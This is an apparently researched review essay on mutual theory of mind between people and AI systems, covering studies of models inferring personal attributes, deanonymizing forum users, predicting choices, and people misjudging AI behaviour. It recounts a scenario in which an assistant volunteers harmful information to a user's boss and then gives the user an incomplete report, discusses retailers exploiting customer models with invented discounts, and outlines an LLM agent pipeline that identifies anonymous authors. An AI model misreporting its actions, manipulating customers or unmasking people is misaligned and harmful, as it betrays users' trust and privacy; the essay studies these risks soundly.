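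Weisz and colleagues present "Always Happy to Help" as the utopian story, but something goes wrong in it too. Brian's assistant, Al, answers his messages while he concentrates on programming. When his boss asks whether his team's rate of work is good, Al volunteers that the team usually gets through far more, and she asks whether they are slacking off. Al later tells Brian only that his boss had a question and that it gave her the information she needed. Brian is grateful because he doesn't know what Al left out. Al has modelled his wish for quiet but apparently not his interest in what his boss thinks of him.

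### Two different kinds of theory

Yin and colleagues favour the mutual framework but argue that the two sides do different things within it. People anthropomorphise, while the system fits a statistical model to their behaviour. If that is right, the phrase "mutual theory of mind" covers two different processes. They propose studying how the system changes what people do when they work with it, instead of asking whether it has a theory of mind. Zhang and colleagues, for example, were able to count burgers without settling what the agent understood.

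That reply is sound as far as measuring results goes. But Yin and colleagues overreach when they take the poor scores with two-way messaging to suggest that pretending an AI system has a theory of mind may hinder collaboration. Zhang and colleagues did not tell the players what either agent could do, and the agent with the module scored about as well as the one without it. The extra work of messaging explains the poor scores better.

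The difference in kind matters most when a pair is working badly together and someone has to fix the problem. When a colleague misjudges Priya, she can usually correct the misunderstanding by explaining herself at length. With an agent like Jill Watson, a long explanation may produce a worse answer than a short question. The team would be able to tell from its results that something was wrong, but not that Priya was trying to fix it in a way that only works on people.

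### Mutual does not mean equal

The framework requires each side to shape the other's interpretation, but the two interpretations need not be equally accurate, and the two sides need not have equal means of improving them. Students revised their opinions of Jill Watson over ten weeks, but Jill Watson could not revise anything. In Zhang and colleagues' kitchen, the agent with the module had a complete record of the game, while the player had to rely on memory. In the washing-machine negotiation, the customer and the assistant shape each other's interpretations with every message, yet the assistant may still anticipate her far better than she anticipates it.

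The user is at a further disadvantage in the recognition stage because she can recognise only what the system's replies reveal. If an assistant models the customer as desperate but its replies never show this, she won't know to correct it. Weisz and colleagues suggest that users may need to be able to inspect and correct the system's model of them.

Much also depends on how a system uses its second-order model, its estimate of what a person believes about it. Wang and Goel suggest that an agent should notice when someone thinks it works by magic, and explain itself in more mechanical terms so that the person relies on it less. A retailer could use the same estimate to find customers who would believe an invented "last discount". The framework describes both uses equally well, and which one a system is put to depends on the operator's aims.

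Some evidence suggests that people's understanding of AI systems is hard to correct. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that information about risks lowered people's trust in language models as a source of health information (Cohen's d = 0.45) but did not, overall, make them more confident about when to rely on these models. Only those who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge gained confidence. An agent that could estimate what each user already understands might therefore do better than a standard warning.

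The evidence on exploitation is weaker. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that people who trusted an assistant's competence relied on it more, so a seller might try to inflate that trust. But the study measured trust after people had made their decisions, so relying on the assistant may have raised their trust in it. The two features the study varied, warmth and the use of context, did not change trust significantly.

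A system could also mislead people without anyone intending it. Wang and colleagues want an agent to cater to users' perceptions and help them better understand what it can do, but these aims can conflict. Their surveys measured how humanlike, intelligent and likeable Jill Watson seemed to students, but not how accurately students understood it. A student could rate it highly while wrongly expecting it to forecast the class's grades. If an agent adjusted its replies to raise such ratings, students might like it more while understanding it less. Researchers could check this better by asking students, before and after the agent adjusts, which questions they expect it to answer correctly.

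## How well AI systems predict and read people

A shop's assistant can use its model of a customer to help her or to exploit her, but the model isn't much use for either unless it is accurate. Accuracy depends heavily on what the assistant is trying to work out, such as which city she lives in, how anxious she is, or whether she will accept the next offer. Researchers have tested how well language models infer facts about people, judge their personalities and predict their choices, mostly using models that newer ones have since replaced. Few of these studies gave people the same task, so much of the evidence doesn't show whether AI systems do better than people would.

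### Facts that people give away

In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 inferred that someone who complained online about being stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn" probably lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre more than elsewhere. The paper is an early study of what language models can infer about the author of a text. The researchers gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer up to eight attributes of each user, including age, income, occupation and location.

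GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that was right 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 model. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 97.8 per cent for sex to 62.5 per cent for income. Its 86.2 per cent for location is more impressive than its figure for sex, because it had to name the place without a list to choose from. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 per cent of the time after a commercial tool had removed every place name it could detect.

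In this study, an answer counted as right if it matched a label written by the researchers, who didn't know the commenters but had read the same comments. The researchers could also see which forums the comments came from and search the web in difficult cases, so GPT-4 reached most of their conclusions with less information. The study can't show that GPT-4 read people better than the researchers did, because every disagreement counted as an error by the model. If both wrongly took a woman for a man because of her hobbies, their shared mistake counted as a success. GPT-4 had a clearer advantage in speed and expense. Staab and colleagues estimate that it needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time.

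In *IP-Dialog*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared people and models more directly by giving both the same 100 short dialogues between a user and an assistant and asking them to infer attributes such as the user's age, profession and health. People got 62.0 per cent of the values right, GPT-4o 65.6 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 71.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B 38.8 per cent. But the human score comes from only two annotators, who each labelled half of the dialogues, so a third could easily have erased GPT-4o's lead. The users in the dialogues were also invented, which matters a good deal.

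### Putting a name to an anonymous author

Enough small facts can identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew who these users were because they had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts. An AI agent with web access then tried to identify who had written them. It named 226 users correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and made no guess for nearly all the rest. This cost $1 to $4 per person.

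In a larger test, the system started from a LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Language models first summarised what each account revealed about its owner. A search then picked out the 100 most similar accounts, Grok 4.1 Fast chose the most likely match, and GPT-5.2 judged whether it belonged to the same person. The system could decline to answer, and with the threshold for answering set so that 99 per cent of its answers were correct, it found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from one that had identified Netflix users by their film ratings, found 0.1 per cent. The search step without the two reasoning models found 4.4 per cent, so most of the improvement came from adding those models.

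The test profiles used by Lermen and colleagues belonged to people who had linked their forum account to their CV, and so were not trying very hard to hide. The researchers say these profiles were much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts. They also tried a harder task, matching Reddit users across forums using only what the users had written about films. With a threshold that made 90 per cent of its answers correct, the system found 8.5 per cent of users. Its success depended largely on how much people had written. It found 3.1 per cent of those who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

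The system relies on clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, so Lermen and colleagues attribute its advantage to cost rather than ability. A good investigator might do as well on a single target in an afternoon, but nobody would pay one to go through thousands of shoppers. A company that could do this cheaply could connect an anonymous chat to everything else it holds about a customer.

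### Personality

Psychologists often describe personality with five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested whether language models could infer these traits from interviews with 518 American adults. Participants talked about their daily lives and about good and bad experiences, and filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire in the same session. GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama 3.3 model and a DeepSeek model then scored each person's traits from the transcript.

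The researchers measured accuracy by correlating the models' scores with the questionnaire's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness, which means the model's scores accounted for about 6 per cent of the differences between people (0.25 squared). The Llama model's scores for extraversion had a correlation of −0.10, slightly worse than if it had given everyone the same score.

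When the researchers repeated the test, they got almost the same scores each time. People who check an AI system's assessment of them by asking twice may therefore be misled, because the system can give the same wrong answer both times.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2026), the same group (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues) also trained smaller models on the transcripts. Every correlation stayed below 0.26. The two papers appear to use the same interviews, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. But Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peters and Matz, who used different texts and also found correlations below 0.30.

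These scores may reflect the limits of the material as much as those of the models. A ten-item questionnaire has only two questions per trait, so its scores are noisy, and even a perfect judge of character would get a correlation well below 1. Fifteen minutes of talk about stressful events may also reveal little about how someone behaves at a party. Zhu and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-4 received people's actual personality scores and filled in questionnaires on their behalf. Its answers correlated with theirs at above 0.90. The model could evidently predict how an anxious person answers a questionnaire, but it is harder to work out from a conversation who is anxious.

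An older result also suggests that accuracy depends on the data available about a person. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) used a simple statistical model to predict personality from the pages people had "liked" on Facebook. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own questionnaire answers, against 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. The model did better than friends, years before chatbots, because it had a long record of small choices to work from. A company with years of someone's orders and searches has a similar record, but a chatbot talking to that person for the first time does not.

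### Choices in experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict what people will do. Its training data came from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. In one typical task, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and must decide whether to stick with the one that has paid well or learn more about the other.

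The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the person's actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised formulas psychologists had developed for these tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice about a 64 per cent chance, compared with 57 per cent for the formulas and 56 per cent for Llama. Centaur beat the formulas in all but one experiment.

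Centaur also did better than the specialised formula when some tasks were changed. Its training data included a task about spaceships looking for treasure. When the same task involved magic carpets instead, Centaur scored 0.51 and the formula 0.61 (lower is better). The training data included no slot-machine task with three options, and on one of these Centaur scored 0.42 and the formula 0.98.

These results are strong, but they compare Centaur with formulas rather than with people trying to guess what someone else would choose. Its input also included each participant's earlier choices in the same experiment. A shop's AI assistant would have that kind of record only if a customer haggled with it repeatedly.

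### When one word changes

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, doubted that large language models predict people beyond familiar material. They took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, which changed the meaning a great deal. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They recruited Americans online to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and kept 374 people's answers.

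People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48 when it was reworded. GPT-4o mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82, although its instructions explained that strange wording was not a mistake. Across the original scenarios, the models' ratings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with people's average ratings. For the reworded ones, the correlation fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o mini and 0.61 for Centaur, which Binz and colleagues had built by training a Llama model on ten million human choices. That training hadn't helped, since the correlation for the original Llama model was 0.64.

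Rewording a question is one of the simplest interventions. These models scored nearly perfectly on the original questions but failed Brunnermeier's test of understanding when the same questions were reworded.

However, the drop in correlation probably overstates the failure. People's average ratings of the reworded scenarios were closer together, and correlations tend to fall when there is less variation to predict. Some of the new scenarios were also odd, such as one in which a lift door closes on "an elderly mosquito". More importantly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini were old or small models even in 2025. A current leading model may well distinguish shaming from shaving, so the exact figures should not be applied to it. The lesson about testing still applies, because a newer model could fail on subtler changes that nobody has thought to test.

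### The average person and this person

Schröder and colleagues report correlations of 0.97 and above, while the interview studies report 0.25 at best, but the two figures measure different tasks. The 0.97 measures how well a model predicts which of 30 scenarios people find worse on average, while the 0.25 measures how well a model predicts which of 518 people are more conscientious than others. A model can be excellent at the first task and useless at the second, so the gap does not show that morality is easier to predict than personality.

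One of the reworded scenarios shows how far apart the two tasks can be. Someone campaigns to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners. The average rating was −1.35, but people disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.93. Suppose a system predicts the same rating p for everyone. If μ is the true average and σ the standard deviation, then

average squared error = (μ − p)² + σ²

Better knowledge of the average person can reduce the first term to zero but doesn't change the second. Even a system that predicted the average exactly would typically be wrong by about three points for any one person, on a scale that spans eight points. GPT-4o mini's prediction of 3.81 gives a typical error of almost six. Reducing the error below about three points requires information that distinguishes one person from another.

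Much of what looks like individual prediction is based on groups of similar people. If an assistant has labelled a customer "urgent, price-sensitive" and predicts that she will pay $600, it is predicting the average for customers with that label. Adding her age and postcode gives the average for a smaller group. A retailer can profit from such predictions because they only need to be right overall. But the retailer knows less about her than the word "personalised" suggests, and the prediction may be badly wrong for her.

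### Why invented users are easier to read

Tests with invented users blur this distinction. In *IP-Dialog*, the study in which Claude beat the two annotators, GPT-4o wrote the dialogues from a list of attributes, adding one exchange for each. It then tried to infer the attribute from the exchange, and rewrote the exchange if it failed. The finished test therefore consists of people whose attributes a language model had already been able to infer. Real customers are not selected this way, and many conversations about washing machines contain no clue to the customer's profession.

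The test also asks models to predict behaviour, such as whether the user will attend a live basketball game this weekend. The user isn't real, so there is no actual outcome to check, and GPT-4o supplied the reference answer by reasoning from his attributes. On a sample of 50 questions from the test, GPT-4o scored 81.8 and human annotators scored 68.8. Peng and colleagues take such results as a sign that models have the advantage on these tasks, but where GPT-4o wrote the answers, the score partly measures agreement with GPT-4o's guesses.

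An invented sports fan goes to the game because he has few other traits. A real fan may miss it because he has a cold or a wedding to attend. In effect, the test measures how well a system predicts what a typical person with these attributes would do. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic dialogues may differ from real conversations. Annotators could hardly tell the synthetic dialogues from human ones, with 52.2 per cent accuracy, but a dialogue can sound natural and still contain far more clues than people usually provide.

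Staab and colleagues' chatbot experiment has the same weakness. For ethical reasons, they did not test the chatbot on real people, so GPT-4 played the users too. The chatbot steered friendly conversations towards revealing users' location, age and sex, and inferred 59.2 per cent of these correctly.

### Digital twins and people's own answers

A tougher test is to model individual people and compare each model's answers with the person's own. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) did this with 1,052 Americans, who each gave a two-hour interview about their lives. A language model then used each transcript to predict how that person would answer survey questions.

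People do not always give the same answers twice, so the researchers had participants retake the survey two weeks later. People repeated about 81 per cent of their answers, and the agents got about 69 per cent right, which gives the agents an adjusted score of 85 per cent (69 divided by 81). Repeating an answer is not quite the same as predicting it, but it is the closest comparison with self-knowledge here, and people did clearly better than the agents. Agents given only basic demographic facts had adjusted scores about 14 points lower. The interviews did add something about the individual, but most of the accuracy was available without them.

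Later results for such "digital twins" were weaker. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025) compared twins with their human originals on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did. This fits the evidence reviewed by Schröder and colleagues that models often reproduce average responses but not the variety among people. A twin may do well on the political and social attitudes that surveys usually ask about, since these tend to correlate, but do little better than a stranger on new questions.

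### Where AI systems are ahead of people

AI systems are now clearly better than people at searching large amounts of writing for clues to someone's identity. No person could compare one profile with 89,000 accounts at a reasonable cost. Newer models will probably widen this gap, since accuracy in these studies rose with model size and, at the strictest threshold, with reasoning effort.

The best models infer ordinary facts about a person, such as age or location, roughly as well as an attentive stranger who reads the same text, and they know more obscure local details than most strangers do. Their advantage over people who deal with that person is less certain, because a neighbour, for example, already knows where the person lives.

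Centaur predicts people's repeated choices in controlled experiments better than any other predictor tested on them, but nobody has shown that it beats a person who has watched the same choices. The evidence that AI can outpredict people is stronger for long behavioural records. With enough Facebook likes, even a simple model predicted personality better than friends did, and there is no obvious reason a modern system with richer records would do worse.

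The evidence does not show that AI systems are ahead at judging someone's character from a short conversation, predicting how a particular person will answer an unfamiliar question, or anticipating how people will react when a familiar situation changes in a small but important way. Most of those tests used models that are now out of date, so the gap may have narrowed. But part of the difficulty would remain even with better models, because a few messages contain little information about what makes a person unusual.

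Predicting the lowest price at which the washing-machine customer will walk away is one of these difficult problems. The assistant can probably tell from one chat that she is in a hurry, and may guess her age, but her limit depends on her savings, her pride and how much she minds washing her clothes at her sister's. A retailer that has watched her shop for ten years might estimate it well, with or without a chatbot.

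## How well people predict AI systems

The washing-machine customer, in turn, has to guess whether the assistant will lower its price if she waits, and whether its reason for refusing $550 indicates how it would respond to $575. Researchers have put people in a similar position by showing them one answer from a language model and asking them to predict its answer to another question. People do well when the new question is similar to the first, but badly when an important condition changes.

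### Guessing the next answer

*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well someone who has seen a system's answer and explanation can predict its answers to related questions. To measure it, researchers ask the system a question and record its answer and explanation. They then change the question and ask a person to predict the system's new answer, even if that answer seems wrong. An explanation passes the test if people predict better with it than without it.

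For example, a model might answer that dolphins swim and explain that all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are correct.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently, to predict GPT-4's answers. In one example, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The volunteers had to predict its answer if the Oscars were altered to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins, once without seeing GPT-4's explanation for its first answer and once with it. The explanation said that pins need particular dimensions and weights, that Oscars are meant to honour acting, and that the game would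 damage them. The changed question removes only the objection about size and weight, so whether a reader predicts yes or no depends on which objection they think decided the first answer.

The table shows how often the volunteers were right.

| Change to the question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity word changed ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
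| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Condition reversed (the altered Oscars) | 36% | 40% |
| New question written freely by a language model | 53% | 53% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

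With two possible answers, 61.4 per cent corresponds to a skill of about 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the questions where the researchers had reversed a condition, skill was −0.28, which is worse than tossing a coin. This is the systematic misreading that Brunnermeier's definition requires. However, the result rests on only 100 predictions, and GPT-4 is an old model.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, which seemed to benefit far more from explanations. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the judges could decline to guess, and declining counted as an error. In one typical case, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35 to 50 per cent, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 82 to 86 per cent. Most of the improvement came from guessing more often. The judges also made the same predictions as the volunteers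 only about 60 per cent of the time, so they are poor substitutes for people in this test.

The volunteers' notes suggest that they predicted well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, but that a persuasive detail could mislead them. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer dropped a correct prediction and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

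### Explanations of longer answers

Yes-or-no answers are easy to score, but people mostly ask chatbots for longer text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to news summaries and medical suggestions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an answer and an explanation, which the researchers split into separate points using the same model. Student annotators then checked how many of the points also held for the model's answer to a related input. For news summaries, 81 per cent of the points held when the model reasoned before answering, and 89 per cent when it explained its answer afterwards. For medical suggestions, the figures were 51 and 59 per cent.

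With GPT-4 Turbo as an automated annotator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93 and 84 per cent on summaries, GPT-4 scored 84 and 78, and Llama 3.3 scored 74 and 66. All three scored between 46 and 66 per cent on medical suggestions. Medical advice can change with a single detail. For example, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up for longer, but to stop taking a caffeine supplement if the question mentions one.

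These figures measure how consistently a model follows its own explanations rather than how well people predict it. The annotators checked answers they could already see. The study also had no comparison without explanations, which matters because people could guess some things without one, such as that a news summary will mention the main event. The medical scores are less reliable because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57 per cent of those explanations correctly.

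### From one success to the next

Users often have no explanation to rely on and extrapolate from what they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For instance, people who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2 got the arithmetic question wrong even though it had got the economics question right.

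The researchers trained a small model to predict such revisions, used it to estimate what people would expect of eight language models, and compared these expectations with the models' actual answers. They scored each expectation as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the estimated belief that it will be right, and α is the weight given to foreseeing errors. An α of 1 suits someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, and an α of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99 per cent sure. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight when α was 1 (0.569) and the lowest when α was 99 (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can do worse where mistakes are costly, because its successes make people overconfident.

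The models differ very little, and the best score at the highest stakes was only 0.392. With α at 99, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the scores for all eight models imply that people would have given the models roughly a 60 per cent chance of being right on questions that the models got wrong.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which 577 American adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones, although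 the researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to worry people more.

Bids fell by 6 cents, less than the failures warranted. To someone who cares only about expected winnings, a tool that works nine times in ten is worth 45 cents and one that works half the time is worth 25, a difference of 20 cents. However, participants had to write the tool's instructions, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own instructions.

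### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

A language model's internal probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were worse than the models' own probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when those answers were no more accurate. Both the overestimation and the disadvantage in spotting wrong answers shrank when the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, for example by opening a low-probability answer with an expression of doubt.

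People may overestimate models' accuracy less in daily use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Participants accustomed to asking easier questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

Wording that conveys a model's confidence helps people spot errors only as far as that confidence tracks whether the answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) reports that models are typically more confident in a randomly chosen right answer to a factual question than in a randomly chosen wrong one 70 to 85 per cent of the time. Many errors therefore sound as certain as correct answers. Asking a model how sure it is can also mislead. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four answers, only one of which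 could be correct. The ratings should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average totals ranged from about 198 to 315 per cent when the researchers presented the answers as the model's own, and from 135 to 243 per cent when the answers came from a user.

### Expecting the AI to choose as we would

People now hand AI agents many questions that have no correct answer, such as how much risk to take with savings. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), people made a range of economic choices and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had.

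He and colleagues describe these two errors with one formula:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × b

Here b is the difference between the AI's choice and the average person's. Someone who understands the AI perfectly has r = 1 and ρ = 0. A lower r means treating the AI more like a typical human, and a higher ρ means treating it more like oneself. For illustration, suppose the average person would give $40 out of $100 to charity, the AI would give $60, and a particular user would give $10. If her ρ is 0.5 and her r is 0.25, she predicts that the AI will give $30. If she lets it decide, it will give twice that, which is even further from the $10 she would give. He and colleagues show that such errors can lead people to delegate too much, and that a better-aligned AI can leave some people worse off because they delegate to it when they shouldn't.

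GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and a newer model's choices may be closer to what people expect. But people with different tastes will still tend to predict different choices from the same AI, so some of them will be wrong.

### Why social intuition misfires

The participants in He and colleagues' study also predicted other people's choices. They relied on their own preferences about as much as they did when predicting the AI's choices, but their predictions were substantially more accurate. This approach works tolerably well because people are similar to one another, so it fails on a system that differs from them. *Position* (2024), which reviews the psychology of anthropomorphism, argues that people, including AI experts, use what they know of themselves as a ready basis for guesses about unfamiliar agents.

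A common explanation for why people find AI systems hard to predict is that these systems have no body or life history like ours. A shopper can guess that a tired salesman wants to close the deal and go home, but has no comparable basis for predicting an AI assistant. Van der Meulen and colleagues note that theory of mind works differently with an entity that doesn't perceive or process the world as humans do. *What should I say?* (Adkins, 2024) adds that a chatbot lacks the gestures and facial expressions that help people read a friend. This is plausible conjecture, but neither paper tests whether a shared body or extra cues would improve predictions. Adkins surveyed 101 people, and 68 of the 89 who answered the question said they rephrase things for AI. So people do adapt to AI systems, though the survey can't show whether they adapt correctly.

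The evidence that human-like wording misleads people is better. Longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments raised people's confidence without good reason, and *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) cites user research in which human-like systems seemed more accurate. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) notes that such wording can come from training data or from a designer's choice. If an assistant negotiating a price writes "I'm afraid I really can't go lower", a buyer may think it has reached its limit, but it could write that sentence whether or not it had.

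Uneven abilities make AI systems hard to predict because people expect skills to go together. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing that they were not. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found large differences in performance between tasks built from the same dataset, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another.

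Language models are also sensitive to context, including details of format that a person would ignore. But people are sensitive to context too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday reasoning questions to people and language models and found that minor changes in wording caused both to make mistakes, often on the same questions. People got 71 per cent right, about the same as the best open model tested. Sensitivity to context explains why answers are hard to predict, but it does not by itself explain why AI systems are harder to predict than people.

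Finally, a company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight without changing the name or logo. What customers had learned about when the old model would give in might then be wrong. This probably makes their predictions worse, but the studies described here don't measure how much, because none of them followed users through an update.

### What people can do with a model that they cannot do with a person

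People predict AI systems well on many routine matters. A user can be confident that a chatbot will answer an English question in English and that its summary of a report will be shorter than the report. Hong and Roth's volunteers predicted correctly about 80 per cent of the time when the question changed only slightly. People can often tell which images a vision system will get wrong by judging how hard the images are to see, according to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), although some mistakes still baffle them.

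A system can be predictable without resembling a human. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is far better than people at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people know what to expect from it. They distinguish between whether a tool's pattern of strengths matches users' expectations and how clearly users can see that pattern. With enough experience, people can learn a strange pattern if it is clear and stable.

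Experts have a much greater advantage, because they can run a model again from the same starting point. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often the shop's assistant accepts $575 after a customer mentions a flood. If she runs the conversation n times and it accepts in a share p of them, the standard error of her estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 runs and p near one half, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. She can then remove the flood and run it another 1,000 times with nothing else changed. No one could do this with a human salesman, because he would remember the first conversation and wouldn't agree to a thousand of them.

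A model can also be copied exactly, whereas the digital twins of people described earlier are only rough approximations. A copy with the same settings and inputs can stand in for the original when predicting its behavior, so a developer can test the copy before any customer uses the original.

Developers can also predict a model's performance by examining its internal activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used simple classifiers on these activations to estimate whether a model would solve a mathematics or programming problem before it had written anything. The model's internal measure of difficulty differed systematically from human judgements, so inspecting it can correct users' mistaken intuitions about which problems the model will solve.

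Testing a model's behaviour is also safer than relying on its self-reports. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared models' self-reported altruism with their altruism in behavioural tests. The self-reported figure was 11.9 percentage points higher on average.

These methods could put a well-equipped developer ahead of an AI system on questions where the system is still ahead of its users. But running the flood conversation a thousand times reveals little about a conversation nobody thought to try, and an estimate for one version of the model may not hold for the next. Most users also have no access to a copy of the model, and few would take the time to rerun a negotiation over a washing machine.

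### Whether experience helps

There is little evidence so far that ordinary experience with AI helps people predict it. A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that people who had used generative AI more were better at predicting GPT-4o, or that they projected their own preferences onto it much less. Hong and Roth's volunteers were mostly heavy users, but they still did worse than chance when a condition changed. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, people still had an incomplete picture of an AI agent's strengths and weaknesses after watching it perform.

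This evidence is limited because it compares experienced and inexperienced users at one moment, which doesn't show how the same person's predictions would change over a year. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating their survey as people learn more about language models. Predictions could also improve without anyone learning anything if newer models behave more as people expect.

People learn most from experience when they find out whether they were right. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment saw each result and knew the tool's error rate before they placed a bid. If the washing-machine customer pays $600, however, she never finds out that the assistant would have accepted $560, so she could haggle with it for years and still believe she was getting its lowest price.

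## What the better predictor gains, and when it harms the other side

A customer who pays $600 for a washing machine that the retailer would have sold for $560 loses $40 because the retailer predicted her better than she predicted it. If the retailer's AI assistant used the same model of her to offer delivery on the one morning she is at home, both sides would gain. The predictions could be equally accurate in both cases, but she is harmed only in the first, where her interests conflict with the retailer's. Two simple games show how much difference this conflict makes.

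### Two games

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins a dollar from the other if the choices match and pays a dollar if they don't. Suppose the matcher predicts the other player's choice correctly with probability p. The matcher's average gain per round is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

At p = 0.7, the better predictor wins an average of 40 cents a round from the other player. When the two choices are equally likely, 2p − 1 is also the formula for skill used earlier, so the predictor's average gain per round, in dollars, equals its skill.

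The other player can defend herself without understanding the matcher by tossing a fair coin and playing whatever it shows. Nobody can predict a fair coin more than half the time on average, so p falls to 0.5 and the matcher's gain falls to zero, however much the matcher knows about her. But she then can't exploit patterns in the matcher's play.

Now suppose two friends have lost each other at a railway station and their phones are dead. Each can wait at the clock or at the café. Meeting is worth a dollar to each, and missing each other is worth nothing. If one friend has a probability p of correctly predicting where the other will wait, and goes there, each gains p dollars on average. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 makes each friend 20 cents better off on average. Tossing a coin would be a mistake here, because it would keep p at 0.5.

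Haggling combines the two games. Suppose the customer would pay up to $600 and the retailer would accept as little as $560. Any price in between is better for both than no sale, so both can gain if the assistant predicts her limit well enough not to hold out for $620. But they have $40 to divide, and each extra dollar the retailer gets comes from her share. A better user model could therefore help customers by preventing failed sales or hurt them by raising prices, and its accuracy alone doesn't determine which.

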